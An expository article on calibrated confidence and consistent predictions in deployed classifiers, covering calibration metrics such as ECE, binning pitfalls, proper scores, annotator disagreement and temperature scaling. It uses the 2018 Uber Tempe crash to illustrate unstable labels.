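# Calibrated confidence and consistent predictions as safety measures for deployed classifiers

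## What a deployed classifier needs besides accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It may sort photographs of skin into benign and malignant, or the objects around a car into vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. Most classifiers of images and text are now neural networks, which learn the task from correctly labeled examples. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, which is the share of examples it labels correctly in a test set kept out of training.

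Accuracy is an average that does not measure calibration or consistency, both of which matter once people or machines rely on a classifier's labels. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. It is consistent if its label stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, for example when a camera moves slightly. A high test score guarantees neither property. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) opens with the point that such a score cannot show whether a prediction would stay the same after a small, harmless change to the input.

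A test set also tends to resemble the training data, since developers often draw both from one source, but the data a classifier receives after deployment may differ. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or snow covers the road. An out-of-distribution input comes from a source other than the training distribution, and sometimes it belongs to a class that the classifier has no label for.

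### From scores to decisions

For each input, the last layer of the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, class $k$ receives

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total, which makes the values sum to one. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability. If the logits for vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the label is "vehicle" and the confidence is 0.844.

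*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) treats the softmax probability of the predicted class as an estimate of the chance that the prediction is right. Softmax does not guarantee that this estimate is accurate, because it only rescales the classifier's scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over the listed classes. If those classes are vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, the classifier will label a horse in the road as one of the three, possibly with high confidence.

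The larger system that uses a classifier's label can act on it, pass the case to a person, or raise an alarm, and it usually chooses based on the classifier's confidence. In examples from Guo and colleagues, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detector cannot determine with confidence whether the road is clear, and a diagnosis with low confidence should go to a human doctor. An alarm is appropriate when an input is so unusual that it may not fit any of the classes.

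Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe the common arrangement for image classifiers, in which the system accepts every prediction above a confidence threshold and abstains below it. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) uses the term "safety wrapper" for a component that withholds doubtful answers in this way. The wrapper turns some wrong answers into missing ones without making the classifier more accurate. Missing answers are easier to plan for because the rest of the system can detect them. An ideal wrapper would withhold all the wrong answers and no right ones, but real wrappers also withhold some right answers.

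### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

A wrapper that withholds low-confidence answers helps more when more of the classifier's errors are among them. Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 test cases with 90% accuracy, and the wrapper withholds the 150 least confident answers from each. The first classifier tends to have low confidence when it is wrong, so the wrapper withholds 90 of its 100 errors. The system acts on the other 850 answers, of which 10 are wrong, an error rate of 1.2%. The second classifier has high confidence in most of its errors, so the wrapper withholds only 10 of them. The system then acts on 90 wrong answers out of 850, an error rate of 10.6%, which is slightly worse than the 10% without the wrapper.

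The second case occurs in practice. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) covers programs that sort software into malicious and harmless. Some of the methods erred most often where they were most confident, so rejecting uncertain samples missed those errors. For most methods, rejection lowered the F1 score (a measure that counts both missed malware and false alarms) on the samples that remained. Better detectors were not reliably better at ranking their own errors. Shin and Kim aim their method at the same kind of error in image classifiers: confident mistakes that go into use because nothing marks them for review.

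A less accurate classifier can be safer than a more accurate one. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two hypothetical models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay put. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who uses model B and ignores every prediction with a confidence of 0.4 never loses, whereas each of model A's predictions has a 5% risk of being wrong.

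The example favors model B, because an investor can skip 60% of opportunities without losing much, but a hospital cannot skip 60% of its patients. It still shows that a model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right predictions from wrong ones, and vice versa. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding its errors. Model B is badly calibrated, because its predictions at 0.6 confidence are always right, yet its confidence identifies every error.

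Galil and colleagues compared 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-V2-XL has a higher overall accuracy than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it can't exceed 95% accuracy on the images it answers, whatever confidence threshold is set for declining the rest. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% whenever it answers fewer than half of the images. Someone who chose between the two by overall accuracy would therefore choose the wrong model for a task that requires 95% accuracy on answered images.

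### The Tempe crash

Unstable labels can also cause harm. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system was controlling the car, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The timeline below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

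| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
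| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system tracked Herzberg for the 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from the positions where the sensors had already detected the object and from a goal typical of the object's class. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, had the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. An unknown object also had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Herzberg was moving across the road the whole time, but each time her class changed, the system discarded the positions that would have shown this.

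The system did not place the pedestrian in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her then required harder braking than the design allowed, so the software held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which predates the final report, says the car alerted its operator at the start of that second. According to the NTSB, the alert came at the end of it, 0.2 seconds before impact, together with a plan for a gradual slowdown. The car did not brake in time, the alert came too late to help, and the operator, whom the design relied on to handle emergencies, was not watching the road.

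The NTSB gives that last failure as the probable cause. The operator did not monitor the road or the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The agency also blames Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traces to a poor safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing, as factors.

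Uber had also removed safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two operators to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's movement, its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

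It is hard to say how much the label flips contributed to the crash. A steady label would not have been enough, because 3.9 seconds before impact the class had stayed the same long enough for the system to use some history, and it still expected a vehicle that would follow its lane. The system also was not designed to assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history when the class changes and to allow for jaywalking. In Uber's own simulation, the newer version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash, but the simulation tested all the changes together. The timeline records labels but not confidences, so the case is evidence about consistency but not about calibration.

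### Five safety measures

*PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which presents a training method for image classifiers, lists consistency as one of five safety measures. Researchers had mostly worked on these measures separately.

- Robustness to corruptions is the ability to classify correctly when fog, blur, snow or similar damage degrades an image. The test applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.
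- Consistency is the stability of the label while an image changes gradually, as under a slow zoom or a change in brightness. The test counts how often the label flips along such a sequence.
- Resistance to adversaries is the ability to classify correctly when an attacker has altered the input on purpose to cause an error. The attack in the test may change each pixel only slightly, by at most 2/255 of its range.
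- Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days, it should rain on seven of them.
- Anomaly detection is deciding whether an input is too unlike the training data for any of the classifier's labels to be trusted. The test mixes ordinary images with noise, textures and scenes from outside the known classes, and checks whether a score tells them apart.

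Improving one property does not necessarily improve the others, and it can make them worse. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues note, for example, that adversarial training makes classifiers more resistant to adversarial attacks but sharply worsens their performance on other measures.

A classifier's confidence also cannot replace an anomaly detector. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) reports that none of the tested scores from a predictor's own output averaged an AUROC above 0.543 at separating shifted camera images from familiar ones. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random shifted image above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

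### Calibration and anomaly detection as help for overseers

The idea of treating such properties together as matters of safety comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). This research agenda divides the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and systemic safety (making a system's surroundings less hazardous). Robustness includes resistance to adversaries and to unusual events, while monitoring includes calibration and anomaly detection because they are useful for the information they give the people in charge.

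Human overseers have to know when to trust a system and when to override it. Otherwise, according to the agenda, they may defer too much and cede control. With calibrated confidence, they can judge how much weight a prediction deserves. An anomaly detector warns them when the system has met something outside its competence, and it can also trigger a fallback. Operators in nuclear plants and air traffic control rooms depend on similar early warnings.

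Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues describe risk as depending on how common a hazard is, how exposed people are to it and how badly it hurts them. They use a wet floor to illustrate how robustness and monitoring reduce risk differently. A young adult who slips is hurt less than an elderly person, and robustness similarly lowers vulnerability. Monitoring lowers exposure, as a warning sign does by keeping people off the floor. On this view, calibration gives someone a reason not to act on a wrong label, but it doesn't correct the label. The agenda has no separate heading for consistency, which seems closest to robustness because it concerns how the classifier behaves when its input changes.

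A classifier's low confidence protects people only if a person, or another part of the system such as a second sensor, responds to it in time. The agenda calls for detectors that catch most hazards and rarely raise false alarms, because people stop heeding alarms that are usually false. Uber's one-second delay was meant to address the same problem, but it used up most of the time that remained. The NTSB also cites decades of research on automation showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the failures get rarer. A more accurate classifier may therefore have a less attentive overseer.

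## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. To measure it, an evaluator groups predictions that have the same confidence and compares that confidence with the fraction of them that are correct. A single prediction cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated, because a calibrated classifier that labels an image "bicycle" with confidence 0.8 could still be right or wrong about that image. Evaluators can form the groups in several ways, and the result depends on which they choose.

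### Three strengths of calibration

Let $p(X) = (p_1(X), \dots, p_K(X))$ be the probabilities that a classifier gives to $K$ classes for an input $X$, and let $Y$ be the correct class. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, distinguish three definitions of calibration. Top-label calibration, which they call confidence calibration, is the property described so far and concerns only the predicted label. For every confidence $c$,

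$$P\left(Y = \arg\max_k p_k(X) \;\middle|\; \max_k p_k(X) = c\right) = c$$

Classwise calibration makes the same demand of each class separately, whether or not that class is the predicted one. For every class $k$ and every probability $q$,

$$P\left(Y = k \mid p_k(X) = q\right) = q$$

Among all images to which the classifier gives a 10% chance of showing a pedestrian, 10% show one. Full-vector calibration groups only those inputs that receive exactly the same probabilities for all classes. For every vector $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$ and every class $k$,

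$$P\left(Y = k \mid p(X) = q\right) = q_k$$

Full-vector calibration implies the other two forms. With two classes, it is the same as classwise calibration because one probability determines the other. With three or more, a classifier can satisfy both weaker forms without having full-vector calibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three classes, here called A, B and C, in which the classifier outputs six different vectors equally often.

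| A stated | A actual | B stated | B actual | C stated | C actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 70% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

The classifier's confidence is 60% in every row. From top to bottom, the predicted class is right 60%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 50% of the time, which averages 60%, so top-label calibration holds. Classwise calibration holds too. Class A gets a probability of 10% in the first two rows, where it occurs 20% and 0% of the time, or 10% on average, and the averages also match for every other class and predicted probability. Yet every row contains probabilities that don't match how often the classes occur. In the second row, for example, class A gets a probability of 10% but never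 occurs.

The difference between top-label and classwise calibration matters when a decision depends on the less likely classes. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis with a 50% probability of a benign tumor, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% spread over a long list of other conditions. A top-label test checks only the 50%, although the treatment may depend on the 10%. Kull and colleagues found this problem in a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. After temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject top-label calibration but firmly rejected classwise calibration. The network's probabilities for one class were off in the same direction at every level, and those for another class were off in the opposite direction.

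Some procedures need the full vector of probabilities to be calibrated. When a classifier moves to a hospital where a disease is more common, a standard correction estimates the new class frequencies by repeatedly reweighting and averaging all the stated probabilities. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that this correction assumes full-vector calibration and that a weaker form isn't enough.

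Most studies nevertheless measure calibration only for the top label, because the full probability vector is much harder to test. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the need to estimate class frequencies for each whole vector instead of for each single number. Even with probabilities rounded to tenths, ten classes allow 92,378 different vectors, and few test sets have enough cases to cover more than a small fraction of them.

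### From predictions to one number

Evaluators usually start with a reliability diagram. They divide the confidence range into bins, often 15 of equal width, compute the average confidence and accuracy of the test predictions in each bin, and plot accuracy against confidence. The points of a calibrated classifier lie close to the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

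The expected calibration error (ECE) takes these numbers into account. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

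Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions that fall into three groups.

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.00125 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.00300 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.055 | 0.00425 |

The ECE is 0.055, and the RMS error is the square root of 0.00425, or about 0.065. The group with the largest gap accounts for 55% of the ECE but 71% of the 0.00425 under the square root, so someone who worries most about large gaps may prefer RMS error. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, which is the largest gap, here 0.10.

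None of these numbers shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the ECE of a two-class model into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The same split works for predicted labels, and in this example the overconfident part is 0.055 and the underconfident part is 0. A safety engineer would want to know the direction of the error because overconfidence lets errors through, while underconfidence sends too many good answers to review.

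Chance alone can produce gaps between confidence and accuracy, even in a calibrated classifier. To estimate how large these gaps would be, Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend consistency resampling, in which the evaluator replaces the real outcomes with random ones drawn from the classifier's own probabilities, recomputes the gaps, and repeats this many times. A calibrated classifier would get about 229 to 251 of the 300 predictions at 0.80 right in 90% of the draws. The classifier in the example got 210 right, so it is overconfident.

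### What bins hide and what they add

The example is unusually simple because every prediction in a group has the same confidence. A real network may give a slightly different confidence to every input, and bins then mix predictions with different confidences. Suppose the bin from 0.80 to 0.90 holds 100 predictions at 0.82, of which 92 are right, and 100 at 0.88, of which 78 are right. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it shows no gap, although confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in each set of 100.

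Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this kind of cancellation can lower the binned error below the true error but never raise it above. For any choice of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a recalibrated network called VGG16 on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. With the usual 15 bins, its RMS error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins revealed an error at least twice as large.

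Finer bins, however, hold fewer cases, so the accuracy in each bin tends to differ more from its long-run value by chance, and the formulas count a chance deviation in either direction as error. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate this effect for a yes-or-no event and a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose true error is 0 and whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $K$ equal bins and $n$ cases, the expected squared error is almost exactly $K/(6n)$ once $n$ is much larger than $K$. With 1,000 cases, this gives an RMS error of about 0.05 for 15 bins, nearly as much as for the overconfident classifier above, and about 0.13 for 100 bins.

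The two distortions bias the ECE estimate in opposite directions, and an evaluator who sees only the final figure cannot tell which is larger. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore treats both as errors that any such estimate has to account for.

An older method from weather forecasting reduces the sampling error by subtracting from each squared gap the amount expected from chance. For a bin with accuracy $a$ and $n_m$ cases, that amount is $a(1-a)/(n_m - 1)$. In the example with 1,000 predictions, the corrections add up to 0.00054 and lower the RMS error from 0.065 to 0.061. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. The correction doesn't detect errors that cancel out within a bin.

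Equal-width bins work poorly for modern networks because most predictions fall in the top bin, leaving the lower bins nearly empty. Equal-mass bins avoid this by each holding the same number of predictions, and Kumar and colleagues rely on them for their guarantees. But they can cause problems when calibration is measured separately for each class. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) computed many calibration measures for 117,702 trained image networks in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*. ECE ranked the networks much as most other measures did, but on a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes, classwise error with equal-mass bins tended to rank them in the opposite order. Tao and colleagues suspect this happened because one bin had to cover a very wide range of probabilities. With 120 classes, nearly all the probabilities for any one class are close to zero and fill the other bins.

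This broad agreement gives some support for using ECE to compare many very different networks, but it is less useful for choosing between two similar ones. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

Errors can also cancel across subgroups, and no choice of bins reveals that. In the example, the 200 predictions at confidence 0.60 have an accuracy of 0.60 and add nothing to the ECE. Their overall accuracy would be the same if half came from an old scanner and were right 45% of the time, and half came from a new scanner and were right 75% of the time. Someone who relied on the old scanner would then get overconfident predictions from a classifier that had passed its test. The evaluator has to measure each subgroup separately, which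 leaves fewer cases per bin and increases sampling error. Multicalibration is the stronger requirement that a classifier be calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection.

### Estimates without bins

Calibration is hard to measure even without bins. If every input receives its own probability, the test data contain only one outcome for each probability, which is almost no evidence about a frequency. An evaluator has to assume that cases with similar predicted probabilities have similar outcome frequencies. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem showing that this assumption is unavoidable. If a model's outputs cover a range around 0.5, then for every estimator there is some data distribution on which its average estimate differs from the true squared calibration error by about 0.125 or more, however many cases it uses.

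Their own estimator keeps the assumption as weak as possible. It sorts the cases by predicted probability and subtracts each case's probability from its outcome (1 or 0). It then multiplies each difference by the next one and averages the products. Under perfect calibration, the expected average is zero. If the model is overconfident in some range of probabilities, neighboring differences there tend to lean in the same direction, which makes their products positive on average. The expected result never exceeds the true squared calibration error and is close to it unless the miscalibration swings back and forth very rapidly.

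Chatterjee and Barber tried the estimator on four classifiers that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. The estimator came closer than binning to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. The binned results depended heavily on the number of bins, and ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but not the other two. The reference value was also a binned estimate, with a correction for sampling error, so the true value isn't known.

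### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues object to the definition of ECE itself, because a tiny change in a model's outputs can change ECE greatly. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. A model that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, but if it outputs 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Binning makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice, the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both inputs fall in the middle bin, where their errors cancel and the binned ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates the inputs, and the binned ECE is 0.499.

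They propose measuring the distance from calibration instead, which is the smallest average change to the outputs that would make the model perfectly calibrated. The distance is only 0.001 in this example because someone who takes the outputs at face value is about as well informed as they would be by a constant 0.5. ECE is large because someone who learned to read 0.499 as "no" and 0.501 as "yes" could gain a great deal.

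The distance is hard to measure directly. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist, although the distance can be approximated efficiently. It also proves that the number of cases needed for an estimate grows with the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for images. Measures that use only predictions and outcomes avoid this problem but are less precise. Błasiok and colleagues show that two situations can produce identical predictions and outcomes even though the distance is on the order of 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. Even the best such measures can therefore only give a range for the distance, with a lower bound that is roughly the square of the upper bound, as 0.01 is of 0.1.

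Błasiok and colleagues recommend that people who use bins shift all the boundaries together by a random amount and add the average bin width to the resulting binned ECE. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, which binned ECE alone is not. But the bound is loose. With 15 bins, the added width is 0.067, so a measured ECE of 0.055 shows only that the distance is at most about 0.12. Narrower bins would tighten the bound but require more data.

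### Calibrated and useless

If 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a program that assigns every patient a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE and its distance from calibration are both 0. But it is useless for deciding whom to treat, because it doesn't distinguish between patients. Kull and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of every reliability diagram and every form of ECE.

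Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that dividing the inputs into any groups and stating the class frequencies of each group produces a calibrated classifier. Stating the base rate for every input is the extreme case, with only one group. A program that grouped patients by the first letter of their surname and stated each group's class frequencies would also be calibrated. Calibration means that the stated probabilities are correct for the groups the classifier forms, whether or not those groups are informative.

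Proper scores, also called proper losses, measure both things at once. They assign a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known, and stating the true probabilities minimizes the average penalty. For a yes-or-no event, one such penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If the event has a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9. The absolute difference is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. Its average penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.

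The two most common proper scores are the Brier score and log loss. With $y_{ik} = 1$ if case $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k(x_i) - y_{ik}\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability given to the correct class. The Brier penalty for one case cannot exceed 2. Log loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the correct class had a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 when it had 0.0001, so a few very confident errors can dominate the average. Different proper scores can therefore rank the same models differently.

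Every proper score splits into two parts. One is a calibration term, and the other measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the prediction is known. Kull and colleagues call the second part refinement loss, and Kumar and colleagues call it a sharpness term. To apply the Brier score to a predicted label, let $C$ be the confidence, let $R$ be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a(C)$ be the accuracy among predictions with that confidence. Then

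$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C - R)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(C - a(C))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[a(C)\,(1 - a(C))\bigr]$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term is small when each group of predictions is almost always right or almost always wrong. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 predictions above, to a classifier that makes the same predictions but always reports its overall accuracy, 0.78, as its confidence, and to the two stock-market models of Galil and colleagues.

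| Classifier | Calibration term | Refinement term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 predictions above | 0.004 | 0.156 | 0.160 |
| Same labels, confidence always 0.78 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Model A (95% right, confidence always 0.95) | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Model B (40% right, 0.6 if right, 0.4 if wrong) | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |

The constant confidence is better calibrated but has a worse total score. Model B has a refinement term of 0 because its confidence identifies every error, and replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 would remove its whole penalty. Model A still has the better total score because it is right far more often. A proper score alone therefore cannot show whether a model is well calibrated, so it is best to report a calibration error as well.

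The split also gives another way to measure calibration, because the calibration term equals how much the best possible correction of the probabilities would lower the loss. Berta and colleagues fit a correction on one part of the test data and measure how much it lowers the loss on the rest. They adapt the loss so that the method also works for ECE. An imperfect correction achieves only part of the possible improvement, so the estimate is too low on average.

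To compare methods against a known answer, they took the outputs of 176 two-class models and drew artificial outcomes from frequencies they had set. Most methods that fit and measure on the same data, as binning does, overestimated the ECE in 69% to 98% of the draws. Versions of the new method overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and the default version typically recovered 84% of the true error. Many of these models were already well calibrated (the median true error was 0.012), which is when sampling error matters most. For a badly calibrated model with plenty of test data, the underestimate that Kumar and colleagues found may be the bigger concern.

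### When annotators disagree

All these measures treat each case as having one right answer, but test labels usually come from people, who can disagree. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators would say that a certain kind of image shows a cat and 40 would say a dog. If "right" means matching the majority, "cat" is always right, and a calibrated classifier should give it a confidence of 1. If "right" means matching an annotator picked at random, the confidence should be 0.6, so no classifier can be calibrated in both senses for these images.

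*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used two datasets with many labels per case to measure how much the choice matters. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments per sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Its pairs are unusually ambiguous ones from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. Dogah tested three image networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of the SNLI and MNLI sets, training each of the nine combinations three times.

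In each combination, Dogah fitted temperature scaling twice, once to ordinary single labels and once to the human label distributions for half of the test cases. Dogah then used the other half to compare the two versions by their Brier scores against the human distributions. Changing the temperature rescales the probability vectors without merging any of them, so the refinement term stays the same and the two scores differ only in calibration.

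The version fitted to single labels did worse in all nine combinations. The gap was 0.002 to 0.003 for images but averaged 0.079 for sentence pairs.

| Language model, smallest to largest | SNLI pairs: accuracy | SNLI pairs: gap | MNLI pairs: accuracy | MNLI pairs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.748 | 0.045 | 0.501 | 0.134 |
| BERT-base | 0.712 | 0.050 | 0.531 | 0.119 |
| BERT-large | 0.534 | 0.053 | 0.523 | 0.074 |

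The main finding is the size of the gap. The gap is always positive, but this means little because Dogah fitted the second version to the same score used to evaluate it. Temperatures fitted to human distributions were about 1.3 times as high as the ordinary ones for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentence pairs, which means much lower confidence.

Disagreement may not explain the whole gap. Dogah fitted the ordinary temperature with log loss and the other with the Brier score, so the two differ in more than their labels. On the MNLI pairs, the ECE was also 0.149 to 0.241 with the ordinary temperature, compared with 0.041 to 0.054 with the other. If that ECE was measured against majority labels, as it was for the images, the ordinary temperature gave poor calibration even on the kind of label it was fitted to, perhaps because the ambiguous pairs differ from the fitting data.

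Dogah also concludes that the gap grows with model size, but the evidence is weak. The differences between the image networks are tiny. On the SNLI pairs, the larger models were also less accurate, which could explain the trend, and on the MNLI pairs the trend reverses. Dogah treats the MNLI result as inconclusive because accuracy there was "near chance," but the models scored 50% to 53%, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes.

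What counts as "right" depends on what the labels stand for. A biopsy can settle whether a lesion is malignant, so a classifier of lesions should be calibrated against biopsies. If doctors who see only the photograph split 60 to 40, the split shows how hard the photograph is to read, and the true frequency of cancer among such photographs may be quite different. For many sentence pairs, there is no fact beyond people's judgments to check against, so the spread of those judgments is the best available target. The photographs in CIFAR-10H are more like the lesions, since a blurred picture of a dog shows a dog even if many people take it for a cat.

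Collecting 50 or 100 judgments per case is expensive, and Dogah notes that it is impractical in many clinics. Only the cases used to adjust and test the confidence need the extra labels, so the training data can keep single labels. A developer with only majority labels can still report an ECE, but it measures how closely the classifier's confidence matches its rate of agreement with the majority. On contested cases, a confidence of 0.95 may then be well calibrated even though a large minority of people would reject the label.

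## Correcting a classifier's confidence

Developers can often correct a network's confidence by fitting a simple adjustment to its outputs, without retraining it. This works because the way networks learn tends to make their confidence errors fall in the same direction.

### How training produces overconfidence

Training adjusts a network to lower its log loss on the training examples. For an example of class $y$ with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the log loss is

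$$-\log p_y = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

Once the network labels the example correctly, every difference $z_y - z_j$ is positive, so multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. If the picture shows a vehicle and the logits are again 4, 2 and 1 for vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, the confidence is 0.844 and the loss is 0.17. Doubling the logits raises the confidence to 0.980 and lowers the loss to 0.02. Scaling the logits up further always lowers the loss a little more, but it never reaches zero.

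The larger logits do harm when the network misclassifies a new image. If the picture had shown a bicycle, doubling the logits would have raised the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly makes hardly any such mistakes during training, so little keeps its logits from growing.

Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on test images rose, so its probabilities were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly.

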